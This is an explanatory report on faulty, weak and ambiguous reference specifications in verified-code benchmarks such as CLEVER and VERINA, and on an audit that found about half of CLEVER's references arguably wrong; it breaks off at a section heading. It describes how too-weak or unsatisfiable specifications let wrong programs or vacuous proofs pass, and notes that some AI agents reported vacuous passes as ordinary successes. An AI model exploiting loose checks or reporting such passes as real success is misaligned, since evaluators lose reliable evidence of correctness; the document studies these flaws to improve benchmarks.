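# Errors and ambiguities in the reference specifications of verified-code benchmarks

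## What is a reference specification, and which benchmarks depend on one?

A verified-code benchmark is a collection of programming problems that tests whether an AI model can write a program together with a computer-checkable proof that the program is correct. Such a proof requires an exact definition of "correct", so each problem needs a specification, a formal statement of the outputs a program may return for each input. A specification usually has a precondition, which states what the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the output must then satisfy. The reference specification, or ground truth, is the version that the benchmark's authors supply as correct.

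Older coding benchmarks don't use a reference specification. HumanEval (164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021), MBPP (about 1,000 crowd-sourced beginner tasks from Google) and APPS (10,000 Python problems) run a model's program on some test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program can pass all of these tests and still fail on an untested input. A proof that the program meets its specification covers every permitted input, but the grade then depends on the reference specification, which someone also has to write.

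### What a proof establishes

Call the precondition P, the postcondition Q and the program f. To verify f is to prove this statement:

> For every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, f(x)) holds.

The formal statement does not include the English description of the problem, so if Q fails to capture what the description asks for, the proof can still succeed but establish the wrong property.

The benchmarks derived from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS mostly use three languages. Dafny is an imperative programming language that began at Microsoft Research and that Amazon now supports. The programmer writes preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. Dafny's verifier translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. When Z3 cannot find a proof, the programmer adds hints, often loop invariants (facts that hold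 before and after every pass through a loop). Verus applies the same approach to Rust, a systems programming language. Its specifications can use unbounded mathematical integers, while the running code uses machine integers that can overflow, so a Verus proof must account for both.

Lean, by contrast, is both a functional programming language and an interactive theorem prover. The specification is a logical proposition, and a person or a model builds its proof from commands called tactics until Lean accepts it.

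*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a Dafny method that returns the smallest element of an array. The precondition is that the array has at least one element. The postcondition has two clauses: the result is no larger than any element, and the result occurs in the array. Both clauses are needed. Without the second, a program that returns the minimum minus one would still satisfy the specification. The specification would then be too weak, meaning that it accepts some wrong output, whereas one that is too strong rejects some right output.

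A program can pass the verifier without being a real solution. Misu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write both the specifications and the Dafny solutions for 178 MBPP problems. With a bare prompt, GPT-4 produced a solution that verified within five attempts for 104 problems (58%). But 48 of those solutions had no postcondition, so the verifier had nothing substantial to prove. After reading the output, the researchers credited GPT-4 with solving only 19% of the problems. With a more elaborate prompt that included worked examples, 114 solutions verified, and the researchers accepted 103 of them after reading them.

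A problem can also come with several formal properties that together fail to specify the task. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from FVAPPS, an automatically generated Lean benchmark. In an election where each voter either takes a bribe or votes for free once enough others have been won over, the program must find the smallest total bribe that wins every vote. The theorems require only that the answer be non-negative, not exceed the sum of all the bribes, and equal zero in some easy cases. A program that always returns 0 meets all these conditions, and the proofs are a line or so each.

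### One entry in full

CLEVER, the benchmark that Thakur and colleagues built, adapts 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems to Lean. Its problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. Slightly condensed, the pieces look like this:

```lean
-- Description: add the integers x and y

-- Reference specification, for a candidate program impl
∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ result - x - y = 0

-- Implementation
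def implementation (x y : Int) : Int := x + y

-- Statement to prove
theorem correctness (x y : Int) : problem_spec implementation x y
```

Here `problem_spec` is the reference specification. There is no precondition, since any two integers have a sum. The proof unfolds the definition of `problem_spec` and uses the program's output as `result`. This leaves the goal (x + y) − x − y = 0, which Lean's simplifier can close.

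The subtraction is deliberate, because a model can copy a specification that reads like a program. Thakur and colleagues show this with HumanEval problem 72, which asks whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. When the specification stated this condition in one line, GPT-4o copied the line as its program and the proof was trivial. Splitting the condition into four separate implications stopped the copying. Thakur and colleagues call such specifications non-computable, because Lean cannot simply evaluate them, and they wrote all of CLEVER's references in this style. These specifications are harder to write, and presumably harder for a reviewer to check at a glance. For problem 160, which involves evaluating an arithmetic expression, they needed several layers of inductive definitions.

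Many problems do need a precondition. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), another Lean benchmark, includes a task that removes the element at index k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. The postcondition is that the array shrinks by one element, the elements before index k stay the same, and the later ones move one place to the left. The entry also includes test cases, some of them deliberately wrong, such as an output array with one element too few.

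### Standard and target

A benchmark can use a reference specification in two ways. It can give the specification to the model, which writes a program and proves that the program meets the specification. Or it can give the model only the English description, have it write a specification (the generated specification), and compare that with the reference.

CLEVER does both, in four tasks. The labels are those of Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, an audit of the benchmark:

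1. SPEC_GEN: write a specification from the description.
2. SPEC_ISO: prove that this generated specification is logically equivalent to the hidden reference. CLEVER's term for the equivalence is isomorphism.
3. IMPL_GEN: write the program.
4. PROOF_GEN: prove that the program meets the reference.

A model solves a problem end to end only if Lean accepts both proofs. The program must meet the reference specification rather than the model's own, because Thakur and colleagues wanted to measure programming separately from specification writing. In their experiments, no system solved more than one of the 161 problems end to end, and the only problem solved was problem 53.

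VERINA also uses its references in both ways. It judges a generated specification mostly by tests, since automatic provers rarely settle the comparison. In its end-to-end task, the program must meet the reference. Ye and colleagues give the practical reason that a model choosing both the specification and the program could make them nearly identical, which would make the proof trivial.

Other benchmarks, such as FVAPPS, use the reference only as a target. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these, assembled from nine sources. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for producing verified code from a formal specification. In the main experiments, the model sees no English description, so the reference is the whole task. The suite includes problems from CLEVER and VERINA but drops the parts that ask the model to generate a specification.

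MBPP-DFY, the Dafny collection by Misu and colleagues, fits neither use neatly. Its 50 handwritten solutions supplied worked examples for the prompts. The 178 test problems had no reference specification, and the researchers judged the specifications by reading them. The handwritten specifications became full references only when later benchmarks adopted them.

### Who wrote the references

The table gives each benchmark's size and origin as its own paper reports them, except for FVAPPS, whose figures come from Thakur and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Bursuc and colleagues.

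| Benchmark | Language | Size | Source problems | Origin of the references | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Lean | 161 | HumanEval | Handwritten | Standard and target |
| VERINA | Lean | 189 | MBPP (49), CloverBench (59), student coursework (81) | 49 translated by hand; 59 translated by a model, then corrected by people; 81 by students, edited by the authors | Standard and target |
| MBPP-DFY-153 | Dafny | 153 | MBPP | 50 handwritten; 103 by GPT-4, reviewed by people | Prompt examples; later a source for other benchmarks |
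| HumanEval translations in the vericoding suite | Dafny, Verus | 162 and 161 | HumanEval | Machine-made, with spot checks by people | Target |
| FVAPPS | Lean | 4,715 | APPS, training split | Machine-made | Target |
| Vericoding suite as a whole | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 (3,029, 2,334 and 7,141) | APPS, HumanEval, FVAPPS, VERINA, DafnyBench, NumPy documentation and others | Mixed: taken over from older benchmarks, machine-made, some handwritten | Target |

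Only CLEVER claims that people wrote every reference. Ye and colleagues accurately describe VERINA's tasks as "manually curated", but OpenAI's o3-mini first translated 59 of them, nearly a third, into Lean from CloverBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs. Ye and colleagues then inspected and corrected the translations. Another 81 tasks began as submissions to a university class on theorem proving, in which students chose problems from sites such as LeetCode and formalized them. In MBPP-DFY-153, GPT-4 wrote two thirds of the specifications.

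By contrast, Ye and colleagues describe FVAPPS as the product of a fully automated pipeline without human validation, and Thakur and colleagues note that only 1,083 of its 4,715 problems have test cases as a safeguard. Both groups were promoting a rival benchmark. But Bursuc and colleagues, who include one of FVAPPS's two authors, also report its results separately because they consider its specifications weaker and more open to trivial solutions.

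For the vericoding suite, a language model wrote Dafny specifications from the Python problems in HumanEval and the test split of APPS. Models also translated tasks between Dafny, Verus and Lean, with several attempts at each translation and the error messages from the previous attempt as feedback. A model then judged each translation against its source, and people inspected a random sample. Bursuc and colleagues knowingly left some incomplete, inconsistent or non-compiling specifications in the release because they regard repairing specifications as part of verification. Their experiments used the 10,868 tasks that remained after compilation, formatting and quality checks.

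These benchmarks also borrow heavily from one another. Misu and colleagues wrote Dafny specifications for 50 MBPP problems, and Ye and colleagues translated 49 of them into Lean by hand for VERINA. Bursuc and colleagues then had a model translate most of VERINA back into Dafny and into Verus. Their suite uses CLEVER as its Lean version of HumanEval. A mistake in an early reference can therefore appear in several benchmarks, and each translation can introduce more, so error counts from different benchmarks are not independent evidence.

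### What the authors said about quality

Thakur and colleagues describe CLEVER's specifications as "complete, implementation-agnostic, and free from exploitable artifacts". Each one took an annotator 25 minutes on average to write and another annotator 15 minutes to review, or roughly 107 hours for all 161 problems. Some of the harder problems took more than an hour. Two MBPP-DFY authors spent about 220 hours on 50 problems, but that figure includes writing the programs and loop invariants and getting everything to pass the verifier.

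Writing a correctness proof also checks the reference, because a finished proof shows that at least one program can meet it. A reviewer reading the specification may only assume this. CLEVER includes handwritten proofs of 10 to 225 lines for a small random sample of its problems. The test cases it describes check the model's program, not the reference. CLEVER leaves out three HumanEval problems that could not be formalized faithfully. Two depend on Python's dynamic typing, and the third computes an MD5 checksum, so its specification would have had to spell out the algorithm. Even so, Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 references arguably erroneous in their 2026 audit.

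VERINA went through more quality checks. Ye and colleagues found many of the original descriptions too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they rewrote them to state the intent, input types and expected output. At least two authors reviewed every entry, and the team wrote proofs for 46 of the 189. They also tested each reference specification on input-output pairs. It had to accept every correct pair (a median of five per entry, which together exercise every line of the reference program) and reject every incorrect pair (a median of twelve per entry, which they made by altering the correct ones).

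A reference that is too strong fails this check if it rejects one of the correct pairs, and one that is too weak fails if it accepts one of the incorrect pairs. The check cannot detect errors on inputs outside the test suite. Full line coverage doesn't help much, because it measures how much of the program the tests run, and a specification can be wrong on an edge case that has no separate line in the program. If the same people settled the description, the tests and the specification, one misreading could affect all three without any test failing.

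## What happens to the score when the reference is wrong, loose or ambiguous?

A faulty reference can make a benchmark reject a correct specification, accept an incorrect one, or require a proof that doesn't exist. The outcome depends on the fault and on how the benchmark compares specifications. An invented problem, returning the largest element of a non-empty list of integers, illustrates these cases.

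Write f for the program and xs for the input list. A correct specification, S, requires that if xs is non-empty, then f(xs) occurs in xs and no element of xs exceeds it. Here is S, followed by three references that a benchmark author might write instead:

```
S    xs ≠ [] → (f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ f xs)
R1   xs ≠ [] → (∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ f xs)
R2   xs ≠ [] ∧ (f xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ f xs)
R3   S ∧ (xs = [] → f xs = 0)
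```

All four follow CLEVER's format, which has no separate precondition, so any assumption about the input becomes the "if" part of an implication inside the specification.

R1 omits the requirement that the result occurs in the list, so it is too weak. R2 has "and" (∧) where the author meant "implies" (→), so it requires the input to be non-empty instead of assuming it. R2 is therefore false on the empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. R3 adds that the empty list gives 0. The description doesn't cover the empty list, but a Lean function must return some value for every input of its type, and 0 is a reasonable choice.

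CLEVER contains real examples of all three, according to the entry-by-entry findings of Sosso and colleagues. The task in entry 90 is to find the second-smallest element of a list, but, as in R1, the reference doesn't require the result to be in the list. The task in entry 49 is to compute a remainder, and the reference requires the modulus to be positive when it should assume this. Entry 152 has the same fault: its reference requires two input lists to be equally long instead of assuming it. Both resemble R2, a common type of mistake in CLEVER. The task in entry 0 is to determine whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold. Its reference allows any answer for very short lists, while a generated specification required "false". This is like the disagreement between S and R3, except that here the reference is more permissive.

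### CLEVER's equivalence theorem

To have a generated specification G accepted, a model must prove this theorem about G and the reference R:

> For every program f: (for every input x, R(f, x) holds) if and only if (for every input x, G(f, x) holds).

Each bracket states that f meets one of the specifications on all inputs. The theorem is therefore true exactly when every program that meets R also meets G, and vice versa. If even one program meets one specification but not the other, the theorem is false, so no model can prove it and CLEVER must reject G.

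Now suppose that the reference is wrong in a way that changes which programs meet it. The right programs, and only those, meet a correct specification, so a correct specification cannot be equivalent to this reference. CLEVER rejects every correct specification for the entry, and every specification that it does accept is wrong. The specification score on such an entry rewards a model for repeating the author's mistake. (A fault that leaves the set of programs unchanged, such as a redundant clause, does no harm.)

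In the audit, Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER. On the entries with a faulty reference or helper function, CLEVER accepted a generated specification in only seven runs. The researchers inspected all seven proofs, and none showed the reference to be correct. In three of the runs, on entries 20, 95 and 97, the agent had made the same mistake that appears in the benchmark. The other four runs were on entries 67 and 160, where no program can meet the reference.

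Entry 95 is the clearest example. The problem is to decide whether the keys of a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case, and the reference wrongly lets keys made of digits pass both checks. The GPT-5.4 agent, given only the description, wrote a specification with the same mistake, and CLEVER accepted it. In a second run, the agent also received the test cases, which exposed the mistake. It then lost credit because it reported the fault in the reference instead of proving its specification equivalent to it.

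### The toy problem under each reference

A program that adds up the absolute values of the elements meets R1, because every element is at most its own absolute value and therefore at most the sum. It doesn't meet S, because on [3, 5, 2] it returns 10, which is not in the list. Since the two specifications admit different programs, CLEVER rejects S. It accepts R1, or any other specification that requires only an upper bound. A model can still prove the right program correct, because every program that meets S also meets R1. But under R1 it can also prove wrong programs correct, such as one that returns the sum of absolute values or the maximum plus one.

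CLEVER has a partial safeguard against such programs. Its check that a program compiles includes some example tests, although Thakur and colleagues exclude test results from their definition of success. Sosso and colleagues found one correct solution that the evaluation software rejected because of a faulty test, so these tests do affect the outcome. A test on [3, 5, 2] would catch a program that returns the sum of absolute values, but not one that returns the maximum for lists of up to 100 elements and the sum of absolute values for longer ones.

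No program can pass under R2. The program that returns the maximum meets S but fails R2 on the empty list, so CLEVER rejects S, and a model cannot prove the program correct against R2.

A program that returns the maximum of a non-empty list and 7 for the empty list meets S but fails R3, so CLEVER rejects S again. It would also reject a specification that requires −1 for the empty list. It accepts only specifications that require 0. If 0 is a defensible reading, none of the accepted specifications is wrong, so R3 causes false rejections but no false acceptances. A model can prove its program correct only if the program returns 0 for the empty list. That is easy when the model sees the reference before it writes the program, as the agents did in the audit's main programming run. A model that has to write the specification from the description alone must guess which value the reference requires.

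| Reference | Does CLEVER accept S? | Wrong specifications that CLEVER accepts | Programs that a model can prove correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (correct) | Yes | None | All programs that return the maximum of every non-empty list |
| R1 (too weak) | No | Those that require only an upper bound | All the right programs, and wrong ones such as the sum of absolute values |
| R2 (unsatisfiable) | No | Every unsatisfiable specification | None |
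| R3 (another reading) | No | None, if returning 0 is defensible | Only the right programs that return 0 for the empty list |

End-to-end success requires both proofs, so a model can succeed under R1 only if it leaves the membership clause out of its specification. It could then get full credit for a wrong program that passes the example tests. No model can succeed under R2, and success under R3 depends on choosing the same value as the author.

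The audit also gives some evidence on the last column of the table. Of the 81 faulty entries, 17 have types of mistake that usually weaken a specification, such as a missing constraint. The Claude agent proved a program correct against the reference for 13 of those 17 entries and 21 of the other 64. GPT-5.4 did so for 13 and 20, and Kimi K2.5 for 8 and 16, although Kimi's difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Sosso and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they inferred from each fault's type whether it weakens the specification, without checking every entry. The counts also don't show how many of these programs were wrong, because a weak reference accepts correct programs too.

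### Equivalence between specifications that no program can meet

The table's entry for R2, "every unsatisfiable specification", follows from the form of the theorem. If R is unsatisfiable, the first bracket is false for every program f. The theorem then holds exactly when the second bracket is also false for every f, which means that no program meets G.

If G is satisfiable, some program meets it, so the claim is false and CLEVER must reject G, even if G captures the description perfectly. If G is unsatisfiable, the claim is true, and CLEVER accepts G once the model proves the claim, even if G has nothing to do with the description.

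Suppose a specification U requires that if the list is [7], the result is both 7 and 8. No output satisfies U on [7], and any output satisfies it on other lists. R2 is sensible on [7], but no output satisfies it on the empty list. The two specifications have nothing in common except that no program meets either, yet U passes as equivalent to R2. To prove that a program meeting R2 on every input also meets U, we apply R2 to the empty list. This gives a contradiction, from which Lean allows any conclusion. The converse follows in the same way from applying U to [7]. The proof never has to mention the largest element. Logicians call a statement vacuous when it holds only because its conditions never do, and Sosso and colleagues use the word for equivalences of this kind.

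The Claude agent proved two of them, on entries 67 and 160, in a run that called for several candidate specifications per entry. The task in entry 67 is to compute the number of mangoes from a string such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruit. The reference requires suitable numbers to exist for the input string, but no precondition restricts the input to strings of the right form. No such numbers exist for a malformed string, so no output can satisfy the reference.

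Entry 160 asks for the value of an arithmetic expression, which CLEVER represents as a list of strings such as "2", "+", "3". The fault is in a helper function that Thakur and colleagues supply with CLEVER and that models may not change. It returns no value for division by zero. The reference uses this helper to define an expression's value, so an expression like 1 // 0 (integer division) has no value that a program could return.

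Two more specifications for entry 160, one from the Claude agent and one from the Kimi agent, passed because they used the same helper. By the derivation above, they must be unsatisfiable too. The agents reported these runs as ordinary successes, and Sosso and colleagues found the fault only when they checked the Claude agent's output by hand. Passes like these can raise only the specification score, because an end-to-end success also needs a program that meets the reference, and none exists.

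Comparing R2 with U one input at a time would expose the difference, since they disagree on the empty list. Sosso and colleagues suggest such a comparison as one possible repair. But an example in Thakur and colleagues' prompts shows a reason for CLEVER's form of the theorem. The task is to compute the absolute value of an integer x. The reference requires, among other things, that the program f return the same result for x and −x. The generated specification requires only that f(x) be x or −x, depending on the sign of x. Only the absolute-value function meets either specification on all inputs, so the two are equivalent in CLEVER's sense. They can still differ at a single input. If f(3) = 3 and f(−3) = 5, for example, the generated specification holds at x = 3 and the reference doesn't. An input-by-input comparison would therefore reject a correct specification.

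### VERINA's scoring rule

VERINA keeps the precondition and the postcondition apart and compares each with its counterpart. Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ for the model's versions, x for an input and y for an output. Ye and colleagues count a generated specification as correct if four statements hold:

- P′ is sound: for every x, P(x) implies P′(x).
- P′ is complete: for every x, P′(x) implies P(x).
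- Q′ is sound: for every x and y, P(x) and Q′(x, y) together imply Q(x, y).
- Q′ is complete: for every x and y, P(x) and Q(x, y) together imply Q′(x, y).

The generated version is "sound" if it admits only programs that the reference also admits, and "complete" if it admits all of them. A precondition that permits more inputs gives the program more cases to handle, so fewer programs succeed, which is why the conditions on P′ may look reversed.

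These statements compare individual inputs and outputs, so R2 and U are no longer equivalent. R2 allows the output 7 for the list [7] and U doesn't, which makes U incomplete. The separate precondition also makes R2's mistake less likely, because the author never writes the connective between precondition and postcondition. But if an author did write R2 as a postcondition, a model that made the same mistake would still pass.

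VERINA's evaluator first passes a statement to an AI prover to decide whether it holds. If the prover can't settle it, the evaluator checks the statement on the entry's test cases. Lean can often compute the answer directly. Otherwise, a property-based testing tool tries up to 1,000 values for any remaining variables. In the array-removal task, for example, suppose a model's precondition requires the index k to be smaller than the array's length minus one, slightly stricter than the reference. The correct test case that removes index 4 from a five-element array violates this condition, so the evaluator marks the precondition as unsound.

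When a statement passes the tests but is not proved, VERINA's verdict is that it "might hold", and nearly all of its positive verdicts are of this kind. Ye and colleagues tried o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as provers, and neither could prove more than 3.7% of either model's specifications sound and complete. By contrast, 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications and 41.6% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's passed the tests.

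When x and y come from the tests, a faulty reference doesn't affect the result, because every reference already agrees with its own tests. Q′ is then complete if it accepts every correct input-output pair in the tests, and sound if it rejects every incorrect one.

Suppose R1 were a VERINA reference, with "non-empty" as its precondition and "no element exceeds the result" as its postcondition. It could have passed the quality checks only if no incorrect test output was larger than the maximum. For the list [3, 5, 2], the incorrect outputs might be 2, 3 and 4, all of which R1 rejects. The correct specification S also passes these tests, so VERINA accepts it, whereas CLEVER would not. But a model-written specification that omits the membership clause passes too. Including 6 as an incorrect output would have revealed the error in both that specification and the reference.

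A stronger prover would make the verdict depend on the reference again. S is not complete relative to R1, because R1 allows the output 10 for the input [3, 5, 2] and S does not. The evaluator also tries to prove the negation of each statement, so a prover that found this input and output could refute completeness, and VERINA would then reject S just as CLEVER does. Ye and colleagues criticize CLEVER for assuming that a sound and complete reference is available, but their own four statements rest on the same assumption whenever the prover proves or refutes them.

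Ye and colleagues also manually inspected 20 random cases in which the tests passed a specification that the provers couldn't confirm. The tests were right every time, but with so few cases, an error rate of up to about 14% is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. The tests are probably weakest for functions that return true or false, where each input has only one possible wrong output.

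Ambiguity affects VERINA through the tests as well as the reference. If the test suite had followed R3's reading, it might contain the empty list with the output 0 as a correct pair. A model that wrote the precondition "non-empty" would exclude that input, and the evaluator would mark the precondition unsound. Ye and colleagues' fuller descriptions make such disagreements less likely.

A faulty precondition P also affects the check on postconditions, because VERINA compares them only on inputs that P permits. If P wrongly required a list to have at least two elements, no check of Q′ would cover one-element lists. And if the test suite listed a one-element list as a forbidden input, a model that wrote the correct precondition would lose credit for permitting it.

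Scoring the precondition and postcondition separately can also penalize a correct specification even when the reference is correct. A model may write S the way CLEVER does, with no precondition and "if the list is non-empty" inside the postcondition. Exactly the same programs meet this version, so CLEVER would accept it. In VERINA, the precondition is incomplete because P′ permits the empty list and P doesn't. Ye and colleagues asked models for a precondition "as permissive as possible", which may encourage them to write specifications this way.

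None of this testing protects VERINA's end-to-end task, which requires a proof that the program meets the reference specification. An unsatisfiable reference makes that proof impossible, and one that is too weak admits wrong programs if they pass the tests. In an earlier experiment by Sosso and colleagues, AI provers found faults in six of VERINA's 189 entries. Two had wrong logic in the specification, two lacked a precondition, and two had errors in the reference program.

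## How was the CLEVER benchmark audited, and how far can the result be trusted?

The audit of CLEVER grew out of an experiment meant to compare AI provers. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, posted in May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the provers finished programs and asked for proofs that each program meets its reference specification. That paper contains the first version of the audit, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* contains the later one.

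### The preliminary study

CLEVER has complete Lean programs for only 43 of its 161 problems and for 6 sample problems, so the experiment covered 49 entries. VERINA has a program for each of its 189 entries, so the experiment covered them all. The provers saw the specification and the program but no English description. The strongest provers were Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, and two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents edit a Lean file, read the compiler's messages and try again.

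Together the provers reported 17 erroneous entries in CLEVER and 6 in VERINA, although the researchers had asked only for proofs. Aristotle tries to prove both a statement and its negation, so it sometimes proved that a program does not meet its specification. In its replies, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pointed out errors and sometimes had already proved a corrected version. The researchers then gave it the English descriptions and the earlier attempts, and it proposed corrections for all 23 entries. The other Claude-based agent proved 20 of the corrected statements.

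Not all 17 errors are in the reference specifications. Four of the 17 corrections repair the program and leave the specification unchanged. Of the other 13, seven change the specification's logic, three add a missing precondition, and three fix an off-by-one or boundary error. One of the 17 errors is in a sample problem, outside the benchmark's 161 problems.

A disproof shows that a program and a specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Harmonic's account of its own run on VERINA, Aristotle disproved the correctness of a program that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Its counterexample was the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2, where 4 and 1 both occur twice. The postcondition requires tied numbers to be in order of first appearance, so 4 must come before 1, and the program breaks this rule. Harmonic describes the case once as a bug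 in the algorithm and once as an incorrectly stated postcondition.

Counts of VERINA's errors also depend on the version. Harmonic reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 entries and disproved 23. Sosso and colleagues count 16 wrong entries in the original version, some of which were fixed in a January 2026 update to VERINA.

The experiment covered about a quarter of CLEVER's problems. It could detect a faulty specification only if the supplied program failed to meet it, so it could easily miss a reference specification that was too weak. Even so, 16 of the 43 HumanEval problems in the experiment had an error somewhere.

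### Design of the main audit

In the main audit, Sosso and colleagues covered all 161 entries and had the agents write their own specifications. Comparing these with the references can also expose references that are too weak.

The May version used only Claude Opus 4.6. The later version added GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, each in a different agent framework but with shared prompts and Lean tools. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour for each attempt, while Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster, had four. Each system carried out CLEVER's four tasks on every entry, with a fresh copy of the agent for each task, and also tried to prove programs correct against its own specifications. Claude's proving attempts cost $2.26 each on average, so the roughly 900 attempts in the audit came to about $2,000.

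The researchers used three prompts for writing specifications:

- The simple prompt gave the agent the description and basic instructions.
- The guided prompt added usage examples, Lean test cases and advice on matters such as edge cases. The advice came from an automated analysis of Claude's first run, which looked for habits in how CLEVER's references are written. The researchers edited it by hand and removed anything taken directly from the benchmark.
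- The multiple-specification prompt, which only Claude received, asked for every reading that a reasonable person could defend. The researchers used it on 105 entries that the guided run had left unmatched.

After each attempt, the agent assigned one of four flags. It used OK if it completed the proof and FAIL if it could not. If it concluded that no proof was possible, it had to give a rigorous argument or a counterexample and choose between the other two flags. MISMATCH meant that the two specifications differed but were both valid readings of the description. ISSUE meant that at least one of them contradicted the description or the tests, and the agent had to identify the faulty one.

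In the simple run, Claude proved 58 specifications equivalent to their references and ran out of time on 4. It flagged 22 entries as MISMATCH and 77 as ISSUE. It attributed 67 of the 77 issues to the reference, 9 to its own specification, and 1 to both. In the guided run, it attributed issues to the reference on 70 entries and to its own specification on only 2, and the mismatches rose to 31. The third prompt produced 290 candidate specifications, up to four per entry. Only 15 of them, on 11 entries, proved equivalent to the reference.

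The researchers then merged Claude's runs into one verdict per entry and reviewed the results by hand. One ISSUE flag in any run was enough to list a reference as faulty, and all 80 listed references had at least one. A faulty reference stayed on the list even if Claude had completed an equivalence proof, as with entry 67, where the proof was vacuous. An entry without a fault counted as OK if at least one of Claude's valid specifications matched the reference, and as MISMATCH if the reference was valid but none did.

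| Merged verdict | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 65 | Claude wrote a valid specification and proved it equivalent to the reference |
| ISSUE | 81 | 80 arguably faulty references, and entry 160, which has a faulty helper function |
| MISMATCH | 13 | A valid reference that none of Claude's valid specifications matched |
| FAIL | 2 | Only timeouts or faults in Claude's own specifications |

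The manual review added entry 160, the one fault that the flags had missed.

### How much the count depends on the counting rule

The list includes any reference that Claude blamed at least once, so it is longer than the list from any single run. Some other counts can be calculated from the published figures for comparison. Here, an entry counts as faulty if either its reference or its helper function is faulty.

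| Counting rule | Faulty entries | Share of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| In the merged verdict and also flagged by Kimi | 62 | 39% |
| Claude's simple run alone | 68 | 42% |
| Claude's guided run alone | 70 | 43% |
| In the merged verdict and also flagged by GPT-5.4 or Kimi | 77 | 48% |
| The merged verdict | 81 | 50% |
| The merged verdict plus GPT-5.4's extra flags | 89 | 55% |

Under all of these rules, the problem is serious and affects between two fifths and just over half of the benchmark. But the exact figure of 80 depends on counting every reference that Claude blamed at least once.

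Sosso and colleagues use Cohen's kappa to measure how consistent the verdicts are. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across prompts, they report kappas of 0.73, 0.81 and 0.55. Between pairs of systems, kappas range from 0.72 to 0.81 for the yes-or-no question of whether an entry is faulty. With about half of the entries faulty, a kappa of 0.72 means that two systems disagree on about one entry in seven, and 0.81 means they disagree on about one in ten.

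A kappa of 0.55 is low for a verdict that should not depend on the prompt. The test cases in the guided prompt explain part of the variation, because a test can rule out a reading that the description alone leaves open. For example, Claude classed entries 20 and 105 as mismatches under the simple prompt but as reference errors under the guided one.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi carried out the tasks themselves instead of only reviewing Claude's findings. For 77 of the 81 faulty entries, at least one of them also attributed the fault to the benchmark. On the other four (entries 20, 97, 103 and 104), the two systems reported a mismatch, attributed the fault to their own specification, failed to finish, or made the same mistake as the reference. Entry 97 involves the last digits of two integers, and both GPT-5.4 and the reference get negative numbers wrong because they don't take absolute values first.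 (In Lean, the remainder when −13 is divided by 10 is 7, not 3.) GPT-5.4's failure to report a fault in this entry is therefore no evidence that the reference is correct.

Kimi alone missed 19 of the 81. On 18 of them it gave at least one MISMATCH verdict, meaning it found that the specifications differ but treated both as acceptable. The systems agree much less on this distinction than on whether the benchmark is at fault. Across all five outcomes, the kappas between systems fall to between 0.39 and 0.61. All three systems agreed on the mismatch verdict for only 8 of the 13 mismatches.

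GPT-5.4 also marked as faulty eight references that the merged verdict treats as sound. Five belong to mismatch entries (0, 29, 30, 57 and 87) and three to OK entries (25, 96 and 118). Claude marked none of the eight as faulty, and Kimi marked only the reference for entry 57. Sosso and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is more likely to label a defensible reading a bug. They add that GPT-5.4 proved programs correct against all eight references. This is weak evidence that the references are sound, because the proofs rule out an unsatisfiable reference but not one that is too weak.

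At least one of the eight flags looks reasonable. Entry 0's reference allows any answer for very short lists, although a list with one number has no two numbers that could be close together. The merged verdict was that this is an edge case the author could leave open. Calling it a missing requirement seems just as natural, and a reviewer who did so would count 81 faulty references instead of 80.

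### Could the models have seen CLEVER before?

CLEVER's repository has been public since February 2025 and its paper since May 2025, so the models may have seen the benchmark in training. Sosso and colleagues argue that this would have hidden the faults, because a model that remembered the references would tend to reproduce them, mistakes included, and its specifications would pass as equivalent. The models also had few proofs to memorize, since CLEVER includes complete correctness proofs for only four entries and no equivalence proofs.

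This argument does not account for the 17 preliminary findings that the researchers posted publicly in December 2025. A model exposed to that report would find those faults more easily. At most 16 of the 161 entries are affected, and the preliminary study could not have revealed most of the references that are too weak. Still, it would be better to use a model that could not have been exposed to either the benchmark or the report.

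The researchers ran such a control with GPT-5.1, which according to OpenAI has a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. They had first tried Qwen3-235B, but it was too weak to be informative. GPT-5.1 checked 16 randomly chosen entries, of which nine are faulty, five are OK and two are mismatches in the merged verdict. It flagged the reference in seven of the nine faulty entries and in none of the other seven. It classed the two it missed, entries 20 and 105, as mismatches, as Claude had under the simple prompt. If its flags had been unrelated to the audit's verdicts, the probability of a result this good would have been about 0.003.

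GPT-5.1 was also a weaker prover than GPT-5.4, completing 31 of 80 proof attempts compared with 52, so a system can find these faults without being the best at proofs. The control makes it very unlikely that the main finding comes from memorized material. It provides weaker evidence about false alarms, because finding no false flags on seven sound references is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 35% at the 95% confidence level.

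### Why writing programs exposed only half of the faults

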